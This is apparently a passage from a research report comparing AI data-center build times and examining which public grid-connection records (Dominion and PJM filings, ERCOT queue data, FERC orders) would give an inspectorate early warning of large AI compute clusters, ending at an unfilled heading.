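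xAI started both of its sites in existing buildings, which saved several months of work on foundations, steel and roof. Colossus 1 took 131 days by Epoch's dates to go from the first work on the old Electrolux factory to 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 122 days usually quoted. The well-known 19-day figure for that site covers only the time from the first rack to the start of training. The equivalent figure for Abilene's Building 1 is Oracle's three months, but that runs until the whole building was working, rather than until the first job ran on part of it.

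Companies and journalists also measure build times from different starting points. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were operating within seven months. Epoch's timeline is more than twice as long, running from the first land clearing in February 2024 to the operation of the same seven buildings in June 2025.

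Microsoft (2026) counts Fairwater from its public announcement in May 2024, which makes the project about two years long, and calls it "ahead of schedule." Land clearing began ten months before that announcement. Epoch counts the building as operational from April 2026, when Microsoft started up equipment, but Microsoft did not call it fully operational until June.

The end of construction is even harder to date. The developer of the Shackelford campus promised to hand the finished first building to the tenant in late 2026. A state filing lists February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch expects the building to be running in August 2027, two years after the land clearing.

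**Horinger** is the only site in the table outside the US. Huawei cleared land for three zones at once in October 2023, and the first AI building was running in June 2025. Epoch had to judge this from overhead images, in which moving fan blades leave colored streaks and working cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapor. A second building did not start running until May 2026. A third followed in August, bringing the site to 170 MW and the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, around 7% of Colossus 2's.

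Epoch finds that Huawei's buildings at this campus have taken about two years on average, from the start of the building's shell to operation near full capacity. It estimates 550 days, or 18 months, for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. Abilene's first building took 16 months, including clearing the land, so the Chinese buildings look somewhat slower, but two Huawei campuses are too few to generalize about Chinese builders. Epoch allows three months for installing the servers, the same as at Abilene.

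### Forecasts and results in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction until the whole site reaches 1 GW. The range rested on forecasts, since no site was expected to reach 1 GW before January 2026. The paper named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW during 2026, and Epoch has since updated its dates for four of them. It forecast that the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin would be running in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. The table compares only the first phase because Microsoft has changed its design for the later buildings.

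Epoch's forecasts were for whole-site power, but its later records give IT power. According to Epoch, whole-site power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. The ratio is closer to 1.5 at Abilene (1.2 GW against 824 MW) and about 1.2 at New Carlisle, which relies on outside air for cooling. The delays in the table use the Abilene and New Carlisle ratios for those sites and 1.3 for the other two.

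| Site | Epoch's forecast, November 2025 | Epoch's later record, in IT power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1 GW in January 2026 | 626 MW in December 2025, 910 MW in March 2026 | about 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW in February 2026 | 490 MW in April 2026, 946 MW in June | 2 to 4 months |
| Meta Prometheus | 1 GW in May 2026 | 471 MW in August 2026, 804 MW expected in April 2027 | about 11 months |
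| Stargate Abilene | 1 GW in July 2026 | 618 MW in September 2026, 824 MW estimated for November | about 4 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | first phase in March 2026 | first building running on April 16, 2026 | 1 month |

Every site missed its forecast, most by four months or less. Epoch made the forecasts only a few months ahead, when it could already see most of the buildings, so forecasts made at the start of a project would probably miss by more.

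The delay at Abilene also affected its last two buildings, 7 and 8, which Epoch moved from July to November in its April correction. Epoch extrapolated the November date from Building 3, which started about seven months after it had reached roughly the stage that Building 8 was at in March. On September 10, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75% of the campus's capacity, but gave no date for the other two.

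The whole site needs about 0.9 GW with six buildings, so the campus passes 1 GW with the seventh. If Epoch's November date is right, it reached 1 GW 29 months (2.4 years) after land clearing began. New Carlisle took 2.1 years. Colossus 2 took between 13 and 15½ months, while xAI had projected 12, which was the bottom of Epoch's range. Nobody in the database has built a gigawatt in a year, and Colossus 2, which came closest, began with an existing building. In a later ranking, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, the largest it knows of.

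Prometheus would take much longer, about five years from April 2022 to reach 1 GW. Even the old forecast of May 2026 would have made it 4.1 years, above the top of the published range, so Epoch presumably used a later start date then. In April 2026, Epoch also removed from its count five ordinary data centers and a tent that turned out not to hold AI chips, which cut the site's projected computing power from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Part of the 11-month delay in the forecast therefore comes from this correction rather than slow building.

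The rest comes from the power supply. Meta put many of its chips in large weatherproof tents, which go up quickly, and planned to run them on new gas power plants next door. Five of the twelve northern tents had roofs by January 2026. At the end of August all twelve looked finished, but none was running because the plants weren't ready. Epoch expects six to start by the end of November. It estimates that the other six will start in July 2028, when their power plant should open, and calls that date conservative. If that date holds, those six tents will have stood ready for almost two years, and Meta could have built them much more slowly without delaying their start.

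Five more Stargate campuses, each planned for between 1.2 and 2.2 GW, began construction between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Epoch projects that all five will be complete in the last quarter of 2028, 2¾ to 3¼ years after construction began. The first buildings should start operating much sooner. According to regulatory filings, the first building in Milam County, Texas, was due to be handed over in October 2026, about a year after work began there, but its chips would still need to be installed.

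## What would a monitor see in the records, and how early?

In Dominion's part of Virginia, the first public record of a large data center connection typically appears about 40 months before Dominion expects the substation to be in service. In Texas, ERCOT regularly publishes the size of its connection queue but does not identify individual projects.

### Which records appear, and when

The load letter and site plan are the most useful records because the developer sends them first and they give the company, location and megawatts. Only the utility sees them, along with ERCOT in Texas. An inspectorate could read them only if an agreement or national law required the utility to hand them over.

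In Virginia, the next step creates a public record. The customer's electricity supplier, either Dominion's distribution arm or a local cooperative, asks Dominion's transmission planners for a new delivery point, a substation where the supplier takes power from the high-voltage grid. The planners present this need at an open meeting held by PJM, the regional grid operator. Some months later they present a solution with the lines, the cost and an expected in-service date. PJM posts the slides online, and once a year Dominion collects its finished proposals into a local plan.

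| Record | When it appears | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load letter and site plan | at the start | the utility, and ERCOT in Texas | company, site, megawatts, ramp schedule |
| Need slide (Virginia) | roughly 5 to 14 months after the engineering agreement | anyone | substation name, county, requested date, early and later load |
| Solution slide (Virginia) | 3 to 16 months after the need slide | anyone | sketch of the connection, cost, expected in-service date |
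| Annual local plan (Virginia) | once a year | anyone | the same details for all the projects submitted that year |
| Route application | after the utility has chosen a solution | anyone | exact path of the new line |
| Queue report (Texas) | about monthly | anyone | total megawatts by status |

The route application, the utility's request for state permission to build a line, comes too late to be the first warning in Virginia, but in Texas it may be the first grid document that gives a location. Some connections hardly need a route. At Bristow, near Manassas, for example, the new substation will be next to an existing one, and Dominion has budgeted only $0.5 million for the lines between them.

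### Eighteen substations in Virginia

Dominion's *Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2025), published by PJM, is the local plan for that year. Supplemental projects are those a utility plans for its own customers and equipment, rather than those PJM requires for regional reliability. Dominion describes 20 of the substations in the plan as serving data centers and gives the need meeting date for 18 of them.

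The table lists these 18 from the shortest wait to the longest. Dominion forecasts separate summer and winter loads, and the table uses the higher one. The later load is for 2029, except at Allen Creek, Tributary and Old Limb, where it is for 2028.

| Substation | Location | Need meeting | Expected in service | Months | First load (MW) | Later load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Creek | Mecklenburg County | Oct 31, 2023 | Dec 30, 2025 | 26 | 12 | 110 |
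| Pegasus | Prince William County | July 9, 2024 | Apr 14, 2027 | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Saltwood | Henrico County | July 9, 2024 | Q3 2027 | 37 | 150 | 300 |
| Gray Bark | Henrico County | July 9, 2024 | Q3 2027 | 37 | 127 | 300 |
| Devlin | Bristow | Mar 7, 2023 | May 1, 2026 | 38 | 0.7 | 111 |
| Tributary | Spotsylvania | Feb 6, 2024 | Apr 1, 2027 | 38 | 7 | 108 |
| Bunker | Henrico County | Aug 6, 2024 | Q4 2027 | 39 | 28 | 104 |
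| Old Limb | Prince William County | Apr 2, 2024 | Aug 1, 2027 | 40 | 37 | 148 |
| Thicket | Henrico County | July 9, 2024 | Q4 2027 | 40 | 123 | 255 |
| Centreport | Stafford | Feb 6, 2024 | July 1, 2027 | 41 | 4 | 136 |
| Palomino | Culpeper County | Nov 6, 2024 | Q2 2028 | 42 | 42 | 120 |
| Chandler | Culpeper County | Nov 6, 2024 | Q2 2028 | 42 | 32 | 112 |
| McDevitt | Culpeper County | Nov 6, 2024 | Q2 2028 | 42 | 34 | 118 |
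| Mt. Pony | Culpeper County | Nov 6, 2024 | Q2 2028 | 42 | 32 | 160 |
| Bristow | Manassas | Sep 10, 2024 | Apr 30, 2028 | 44 | 50 | 213 |
| Meadowville | Chesterfield County | Apr 30, 2024 | Q1 2028 | 46 | 80 | 300 |
| White Mountain | Chesterfield County | Apr 30, 2024 | Q1 2028 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Nebula | Mecklenburg County | July 9, 2024 | Nov 1, 2028 | 52 | 12 | 26 |

The wait ranges from 26 to 52 months, with a median of just over 40. Dominion gives only a calendar quarter for ten of the substations, so the table counts to the middle of that quarter, and those waits could be off by about six weeks.

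These times don't measure how fast Dominion could have built the substations. For 14 of the 18, Dominion expects to finish by the date the customer requested, or in the same quarter. The clearest exception is Mt. Pony, where the customer wanted power on January 1, 2027, and Dominion expects to deliver it more than a year later. The customers presumably knew how long Dominion takes and chose their dates accordingly, but Dominion may have been able to supply some of them sooner.

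Dominion doesn't publish the date of the customer's original request, so a monitor has to estimate how long the request stayed private before the need slide. By Blackwell's figures, a typical connection takes 45 to 54 months from the engineering agreement to energization. Subtracting the 40-month median for 18 large substations places the need slide about 5 to 14 months after that agreement, during the engineering study or soon after it. The developer sent its load letter before the agreement. The estimate is rough because the median is for large substations, while Blackwell's schedule is for data centers of all sizes.

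A monitor who waited for the annual plan would lose much more time. The first version of the 2025 plan is dated September 26, 2025, when the median time left until the expected in-service date was about 26 months, nearly 15 months less than at the need meeting. Devlin had seven months left and Allen Creek had three. The solution slides came in between, a median of six months after the need meeting.

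The 18 sites together are expected to draw about 890 MW at first and 2,800 MW by 2028 or 2029. Thirteen of them are expected to draw at least 15.3 MW from the start, enough for 10,000 H100s on the assumptions used earlier, so a cluster of that size could have power there by the in-service date. Devlin's initial 0.7 MW would run only about 450 H100s, so a large cluster there would have to wait until later in the ramp-up. The slide gives no load for the years between 2026 and 2029.

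### Does Dominion keep to these dates?

The plan lists expected in-service dates but not actual ones, so it doesn't show which substations Dominion energized on time. Three of the 20 data center substations were due by May 2026: Allen Creek, Devlin and Fairfax County's Park Center. In the September 2025 plan, Dominion still listed Allen Creek as "conceptual," three months before it was due. Either that status was outdated or the due date was unrealistic. Without Allen Creek, the shortest wait in the table is 33 months.

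Another entry raises the same doubt. Dominion expected to finish a substation in Norfolk by the end of 2024, but the plan still listed it as under construction nine months later. Dominion doesn't describe this substation as serving a data center.

The schedules changed for both data center projects without a need-meeting date. In September 2022 Dominion presented a solution for the Technology substation, whose customer wanted power in June 2024. The customer now wants it in November 2027, almost three and a half years later, and has cut its planned load from 350 MW to 298 MW. Dominion first presented its solution for Park Center in December 2020, and the revised date was November 2025. Both projects were public about five years before their expected in-service dates.

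Delays like these give a monitor more warning. A monitor who trusted Technology's original date would have expected a cluster in 2024 and might have sent inspectors to an empty site. An unexpectedly early connection would be worse, but the plan includes no way to check for one.

A substation can also enter service before the grid around it can carry its full load. Dominion expects Meadowville's substation to be ready in early 2028 and its load to reach 300 MW in 2029. Studies by Dominion and PJM found that this would overload several other lines, and Dominion doesn't expect to finish replacing their wires until late 2030. The plan doesn't include a limit on the data center's draw in the meantime. Four Henrico County substations have a similar problem, with upgrades to surrounding lines due in December 2030.

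### What the Virginia slides leave out

The slides list the substation and its county, and usually the line it will connect to, but not the customer's name. A typical entry says only "a data center customer in Stafford VA." To find the owner, a monitor would have to match the location with land sales, building permits or satellite images. The slides also don't show whether a site is an AI cluster or a building full of ordinary web servers.

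Dominion also doesn't label data centers consistently. It expects Towerview, in Fairfax County, to reach 300 MW by 2029 and Reed Farm, in data-center-heavy Loudoun County, to reach 162 MW, but attributes neither to a data center. It attributes new transformers at two Manassas substations to "significant area load growth." Some of these loads could be data centers, but Dominion says another unlabeled project, Duval in Chesterfield County, will supply homes and businesses. A monitor who searched the file for "data center" would miss any that Dominion didn't label, while one who followed every large project would spend time on some that aren't data centers.

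The project with the shortest notice in the plan is also unlabeled. In March 2025, Dominion presented the need for a larger transformer at Trabue, an existing substation in Midlothian, to serve a new customer. It expected to have the transformer in service on January 1, 2026, ten months later. The forecast load of 96 MW probably includes customers already on the substation, so the new customer's load may be much smaller. Still, a monitor gets far less notice than the 40 months in the table when a cluster can use an existing substation. Sites under 50 MW that Dominion can serve from its local lines may not appear in the plan at all.

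One campus can also appear in the records as several projects. Thicket, Saltwood, Bunker and Gray Bark are all in Henrico County, Dominion plans to link them with new lines, and their combined load is expected to reach 959 MW by 2029. They could belong to anywhere from one to four developers. No substation in the table is expected to draw more than 300 MW by 2029, perhaps because losing more than that after a pair of line failures would violate Dominion's planning rules. A gigawatt cluster would therefore probably show up as a group of neighboring substations, each too small to attract special attention.

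Some requests appear in bulk before they have individual entries. In its case for more lines between Fredericksburg and Possum Point, Dominion mentions 13 requests for data center substations in that corridor and 14 more south of Fredericksburg, and expects each group to draw more than 3,000 MW by 2032. The 2025 plan has separate entries for only two data center substations, Centreport and Tributary, in the counties on either side of Fredericksburg. The others may be in other years' plans, or Dominion may not have presented them yet. A monitor who reads only the individual entries in the 2025 plan gets an incomplete list.

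### What ERCOT publishes

ERCOT's record, by contrast, covers requests at every stage, including those with no study, but only as totals. ERCOT's rules provide for publishing the queue only as total megawatts, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* from lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) breaks the queue down by size, type, zone and transmission company, and merges companies with fewer than five customers into one category to protect customers' data.

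The queue reached about 474 GW in June 2026, and about 90% of it was data centers, according to Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a Texas Senate committee. The most recent full breakdown by status is from April, when ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW:

| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
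| Studies done and ERCOT's further conditions met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

"No studies submitted" mostly means that ERCOT doesn't yet have enough information to begin a review. The category also includes megawatts that ERCOT reviewed but did not approve, which stay there until someone finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels.

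ERCOT measures running load in two ways. The 5.9 GW in the table is the sum of the highest draw ever recorded at each site. The monthly figure, which ERCOT takes as the amount now operational, is the sum of each site's highest draw in that month. In November 2025, ERCOT (2025) had approved 7,502 MW to energize and observed 3,960 MW running by the monthly measure. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) had approved 8,926 MW and observed 3,966 MW. Approvals grew by 19% in seven months while the running load barely changed. Some of the approved capacity is at sites that are still filling up, and some is idle.

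The totals can also lag behind the requests. In mid-March 2026, ERCOT reported that it had received 137 new submissions for about 140 GW but had not yet added them to the queue. A monitor reading that month's chart would have missed these requests, which equal more than half of the 226 GW that Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives for November 2025.

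Texas collects the details a monitor would want. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a grid connection, and ERCOT sent their developers a survey of more than 250 questions. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the questions cover ownership, controlling interests and plans to generate power on site, and that ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential.

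ERCOT later asked developers for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they would agree, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks developers may be reluctant to reveal exact locations, so it will ask for the county instead. It will not list projects that refuse. The developer of a secret cluster would be unlikely to agree, so this database would help the public more than it would help an inspectorate. An inspectorate would learn much more from ERCOT's own copy of the data.

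The audit covers 247 data centers with requests for 75 MW or more and 214 "medium" ones with requests for between 25 and 75 MW, so nearly half are below the 75 MW threshold of the large-load queue that ERCOT reports on. On the earlier assumptions, a medium site could run between 16,000 and 49,000 H100s, so many of these sites could hold a cluster that a monitor would care about.

### How many requests turn into data centers?

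The load running in June 2026 was about 0.8% of the queue (3,966 ÷ 474,000). lli-radar presents a similar figure, 0.9%, as the share of requests that get built. Neither figure is a completion rate, because most of the requests are too new for anyone to have built the data center, so neither shows that more than 99% of requests are false alarms.

The queue held 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media. At least 411 of the 474 GW, or 87%, therefore entered it in the following 18 months, while a large connection often takes several years. Many customers also asked for power at a later date. Henry's *Large Load Update*, an article for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, reports that most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028. The article dates its figures to October 2026, but its total of just over 200 GW matches the autumn of 2025. Texas Energy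 Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) states that most requests are for projects expected to be operating by 2030.

An older group of requests gives a better answer. lli-radar found 38.1 GW in ERCOT's September 2022 report, nearly four years before the June 2026 figures. ERCOT doesn't publish how much of that group is now running, but it can't exceed the total large load now running in Texas. The table divides the running and approved load by the queue at three dates.

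| Queue | Running load (5.9 GW) as a share | Approved load (8.9 GW) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026: 474 GW | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| End of 2024: 63 GW | 9% | 14% |
| September 2022: 38.1 GW | 15% | 23% |

At most 15% of the megawatts requested by September 2022 were running by mid-2026, and at most 23% had approval to energize. The true shares are lower because some of the running and approved load comes from later requests. Some of the remaining projects may still be built, so the final share could be higher.

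Megawatt totals can also be misleading about the number of sites. If a developer requests 300 MW and ends up drawing 60 MW, only 20% of the request has become load, but a monitor who followed it would have found a data center that can run about 39,000 H100s. The share of projects that developers complete could therefore be well above 15%, but ERCOT's totals aren't enough to determine it.

The 2026 queue probably contains a larger share of projects that nobody will build. If developers completed 23% of it, they would add about 110 GW of load. The most Texas has ever used at once is a little over 90 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW of new generation between 2024 and 2025. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

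A monitor who treated each request as a future cluster would therefore be wrong about at least three-quarters of the megawatts, and probably many more. This fits the estimate, cited by Powell and colleagues, of up to ten requests for every data center that developers build. Even a completed site may not interest the monitor, since it may hold ordinary servers or an AI cluster its owner has already declared.

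The ratios will be harder to interpret from August 2026 on, because ERCOT stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to energize when the governor ordered the audit. Approvals would stall during such a pause even if no developer dropped a project. National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had resumed them.

### Which requests are serious?

An inspectorate with access to individual files could rule out many requests by checking how much each developer has committed. ERCOT sorted its queue this way in 2026 for Batch Zero, its first joint study of many large projects. According to National Law Review, in September it placed 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top tier, "base load", and 158 projects with 127.9 GW in a "studied load" tier. It excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW, about 61% of the total capacity.

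In July, before ERCOT finished sorting the projects, Vegas reported that 315 lacked a qualifying study. Another 47, totaling about 20 GW, had a study but dropped out because their developers had not submitted a simulation model of the site's response to grid disturbances. A developer who had ordered equipment would be unlikely to miss that deadline.

The requests ERCOT considers firmest are also the smallest on average, at about 325 MW, while the excluded projects average about 810 MW. A monitor who started with the largest requests would therefore spend most of their time on the projects furthest from construction.

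The number of projects is uncertain. ERCOT sorted 735, but National Law Review also cites press reports of more than 1,800 in the queue in August. The two counts may define a project differently. A workload estimate based on the wrong count would be off by a factor of more than two.

To check its sorting, ERCOT planned to ask a sample of developers for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with end users. These documents would help a monitor more than the request itself, because an agreement with an end user could reveal who will run the computers. A state hiding a cluster could sign through a front company, but it would have to invent a consistent set of contracts.

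### Duplicate requests and forecasters' discounts

Part of the excess comes from developers who apply in several places at once. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls many of the Texas requests "phantom" loads from large cloud companies comparing sites. Each duplicate is a false alarm at its site, but a set of duplicates can help a monitor. If one company files four similar requests, it probably has one real project, and whichever request moves on to construction shows where it will be. Outsiders cannot match requests to a company in Texas, where ERCOT withholds the names, or from Virginia's slides, which leave out the customer.

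Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's slides on its *Speed to Power* report list rules requiring customers to disclose similar requests as a possible solution. According to the laboratory, PJM already checks for duplicates when utilities ask it to add their large customers to its regional demand forecast. PJM also arranges an outside review and can change the numbers. This removes double counting from the total, but people outside the process don't learn which sites were duplicates.

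Forecasters also reduce the requests they keep, usually with four discounts. The laboratory defines them as follows:

- **Probability factor:** the chance that the project will come online.
- **Utilization rate:** the site's actual peak draw as a share of what the customer requested.
- **Ramp rate:** how long the site takes to reach its full requested capacity.
- **Delay factor:** the average number of months by which projects run late.

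In a hypothetical example, a developer requests 300 MW for January 2028. A forecaster who assumes a 25% probability and 60% utilization expects 300 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 45 MW of load. With a 12-month delay and an even three-year ramp, the forecast is 15 MW by the end of 2029 and 45 MW by the end of 2031.

This works for a forecast covering many projects because their errors partly cancel out. A monitor deciding whether to visit one site can't use the 45 MW figure, since the site will eventually draw either nothing or about 180 MW, enough for roughly 118,000 H100s. The monitor can still use the discounts separately. The probability helps decide which sites to visit first, the utilization rate gives the likely size of the cluster, and the ramp and delay give the date by which inspectors need to arrive.

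Even discounted forecasts remain very large. The laboratory reports that PJM's 2026 forecast includes 39 GW of extra large load by 2030 and 87 GW by 2040, compared with a system peak of 154 GW. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032 has a peak of about 368 GW, including more than 250 GW from large projects. ERCOT intended to adjust this figure after sorting the Batch Zero projects (ERCOT, 2026).

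In Batch Zero, ERCOT also required projects that it moved from the base tier to the studied tier to have posted financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, the same rate the Public Utility Commission's proposed rule would set. A government could afford to post that security on decoy requests to hide a real one.

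## How do faster connection procedures change the window?

The new US rules for connecting large customers mostly speed up grid studies, which take months. They do much less to speed up the construction of lines and substations, which takes years. Non-firm service could save more time, because the customer gets power before the grid can supply the site at all hours, and in return cuts its draw when the grid is short of power. A monitor therefore has more reason to worry about non-firm service than about faster studies.

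### The federal proceedings

On October 23, 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent a proposal on large loads to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. According to National Law Review, the proposal would have put FERC in charge of every large load connecting to the transmission lines it regulates. The proposal also set out 14 principles for a standard procedure.

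On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates instead of a single national rule. The six are the operators for California, New England, and New York, along with PJM in the eastern US, and MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) in the middle of the country. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that each operator had 60 days to justify its rules or revise them. Operators could also ask for a pause, until November 16 at the latest, to write their own proposals. Separate orders were quicker than a national rule and easier to fit to local markets, as National Law Review notes, but the rules may differ from region to region.

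On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve a plan that included an interim service for data centers that had not yet secured enough new generating capacity to cover their demand (Power Magazine, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*). If supplies ran short, PJM would have cut the uncovered part of their demand before turning to the customers it pays to cut back. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

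PJM filed a different plan on November 16, the same day as several other operators (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). On December 1, Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) described all six operators' filings as proposals, with comment periods still open. Only SPP and ERCOT have new procedures in force, and FERC's orders do not cover ERCOT.

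### What each procedure shortens

| Procedure | Status | Stage it shortens | Time on paper | What the customer gives | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP high-impact large load study | in force since January 15, 2026 | grid study | study within 90 days | $110,000 up front, live data, remote disconnection | registration with SPP |
| SPP conditional service | approved June 5, 2026 | wait for grid upgrades or new generation | non-firm power for up to 7 years | accepts cuts when the grid is constrained | registration with SPP |
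| ERCOT Batch Zero | approved June 18, 2026 | repeated studies | about 14 to 17 months from the entry deadline to the final plan | financial security, proof of site control | transmission plan, due fall 2027 |
| ERCOT provisional controllable load | part of Batch Zero | wait for new lines | early power until the lines are ready | lets ERCOT cut the flexible part of its draw | the same transmission plan |
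| PJM Fast Energization | proposed November 16, 2026 | grid study | 12 months instead of 24 | earlier and stricter proof of readiness | registry of sites of 50 MW or more |
| PJM interim service | proposed November 16, 2026 | wait for grid upgrades | early power until the upgrades are ready | cuts its draw within five minutes of an order | the same registry |

PJM's Fast Energization is the only faster connection procedure with a stated saving in months. The others set a deadline or allow early power, so the time they save depends on how long the customer would otherwise have waited.

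### A faster study saves months

SPP, which runs the grid in parts of 17 states, told FERC that large customers often ask for service only months before they plan to open. Their requests fell from nearly 11 GW in 2022 to about 6 GW in 2024, and SPP thinks its slow studies may be part of the reason.

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) sets out the new procedure. The site's electricity supplier asks SPP for a new delivery point and has 30 days to return a signed agreement with a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. SPP then has 90 days to simulate how the site would affect power flows and short-circuit currents. If the simulation shows a weakness, SPP also studies very fast electrical disturbances, which requires an additional $200,000 deposit. If SPP can't finish in 90 days, it only has to say so and estimate how much longer it needs.

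These studies are in addition to the ones SPP already required, and SPP acknowledges that they take significantly more time and resources than its ordinary studies. The 90-day target therefore applies to a harder study, and FERC's order doesn't give customers' earlier wait times. For scale, cutting Dominion's engineering study to 90 days would save six to nine months, reducing its total from 45–54 months to 39–45. The remaining steps would still take three years or more.

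SPP also requires its customers to have enough generation to cover their demand, so it created a similar faster process for power plants that serve a large load. The plant can be at most two substations away from the site. SPP checks the application within 15 days, allows 10 business days for corrections, studies the plant within 90 days, and then leaves 45 days for negotiation and 20 business days for the final contract. These steps add up to a little over six months. The owner still has to build the plant, which must start operating within five years of the study agreement.

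**Batch Zero** studies all eligible projects in Texas together, with the aim of ending the repeated studies that delay them. ERCOT (2026) required their paperwork by July 10, 2026, and plans to tell each developer in spring 2027 how much power the grid can reliably supply. Developers must then post security and prove that they control their sites by a deadline currently planned for June 2027. ERCOT then repeats the study with only the committed projects and publishes a transmission plan in the fall.

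A developer whose study would have gone smoothly under the old rules may wait longer under the new ones. ERCOT's part of the old process was supposed to take at most eight weeks. The 373 projects that ERCOT left out of Batch Zero can't apply for the next batch until summer 2027. Even a project that is admitted to a batch may receive only part of the power it requested, or have to wait for a later batch.

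Texas's new 765-kilovolt backbone transmission lines are also still only planned. Rhodes and Weber (2026), in *The Texas Flex*, expect them to enter service in the early to mid 2030s. The exact routes of some were still undecided in spring 2026.

PJM's proposed **Fast Energization** process would study large loads and new power plants together, cutting the projected time from two years to one, according to *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) on PJM's own news site, PJM Inside Lines. PJM would replace three full studies with two quick rounds of screening and one full study, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

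The program may save data centers less time than it first appears, because Dominion's engineering study in Virginia's current process already takes a year or less. PJM also can't start the program until its current round of studies is further along. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results would come around the end of 2028. If Dominion then took its usual three years from ordering equipment to supplying power, the first data centers in the program would get power around the end of 2031.

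### How a faster study affects the warning

A faster study shortens the warning only if it saves time after the first public record. Suppose a utility publishes a project and starts building only after it finishes the study. If the study takes three months less, the record and the power both arrive three months earlier, so the monitor has as much warning as before.

In Virginia, even if Dominion presented its solution on the same day as the need, the median warning would fall only from about 40 months to about 34. That is still much longer than the 16 months the fastest builders have taken to go from bare ground to a working cluster.

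A faster study may even help a monitor a little, because it shortens the period in which only the utility knows about the project and gives developers less reason to file speculative requests years in advance.

### Non-firm service can save years

Non-firm service often lets a new data center operate without upgrades elsewhere on the grid, provided it stops drawing power whenever the lines are full. The data center still needs its own substation.

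Utility Dive reports that a large load in SPP can take conditional service for up to seven years while transmission owners build the upgrades or new generation comes online. SPP can cut off the load when the transmission system is constrained or in an emergency. FERC approved this service on June 5, 2026 (Certrec, *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*), almost five months after it approved the study procedure.

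ERCOT's version, the provisional controllable load resource, splits a site's demand into a firm part and a flexible part. Rhodes and Weber explain that ERCOT adjusts the flexible part through the same software that dispatches power plants every five minutes. The flexible part can run whenever the local lines have room. The customer carries the risk of interruptions until the transmission company finishes the upgrades.

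PJM's interim service grew out of a dispute about data centers built next to power plants. In December 2025, FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* required PJM to offer these data centers new transmission services, including two with a contracted limit on demand, one firm and one non-firm. Mondaq's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads* describes the interim service as a short-term, non-firm service that lasts until the necessary upgrades are in place. FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026 and opened the new services to customers with their own generators behind the meter, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

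Holland & Knight report that PJM's November filing requires customers to show they can reduce their draw within five minutes of an order. A customer that fails once loses the service for 120 days, and one that fails again loses it for good. PJM wants the new services to take effect on March 16, 2027.

Non-firm service could reduce the amount of warning. In an invented example, a utility needs two years to build a site's substation and five years to finish the upgrades elsewhere. The first public record appears six months after the request, and the developer has the cluster ready within two years.

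- **Firm service only:** the site gets power after 60 months, so the monitor has 54 months of warning.
- **Non-firm service:** the site gets power after 24 months, so the monitor has 18 months of warning.

The substation sets the lower limit on the wait. The wait could be much shorter if the site is next to a substation with a spare transformer. If the substation takes longer than any other part of the connection, non-firm service doesn't bring the start forward.

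The start may also stay the same where the upgrades take longest. At the four Henrico County substations discussed earlier, Dominion already plans to deliver the first power about three years before it finishes the surrounding upgrades. Interim service could help these sites reach full load up to three years sooner, but it would make little difference to when a monitor has to act, because three of the four are already expected to start with more than 120 MW, enough for about 80,000 H100s.

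### Would an AI developer accept interruptions?

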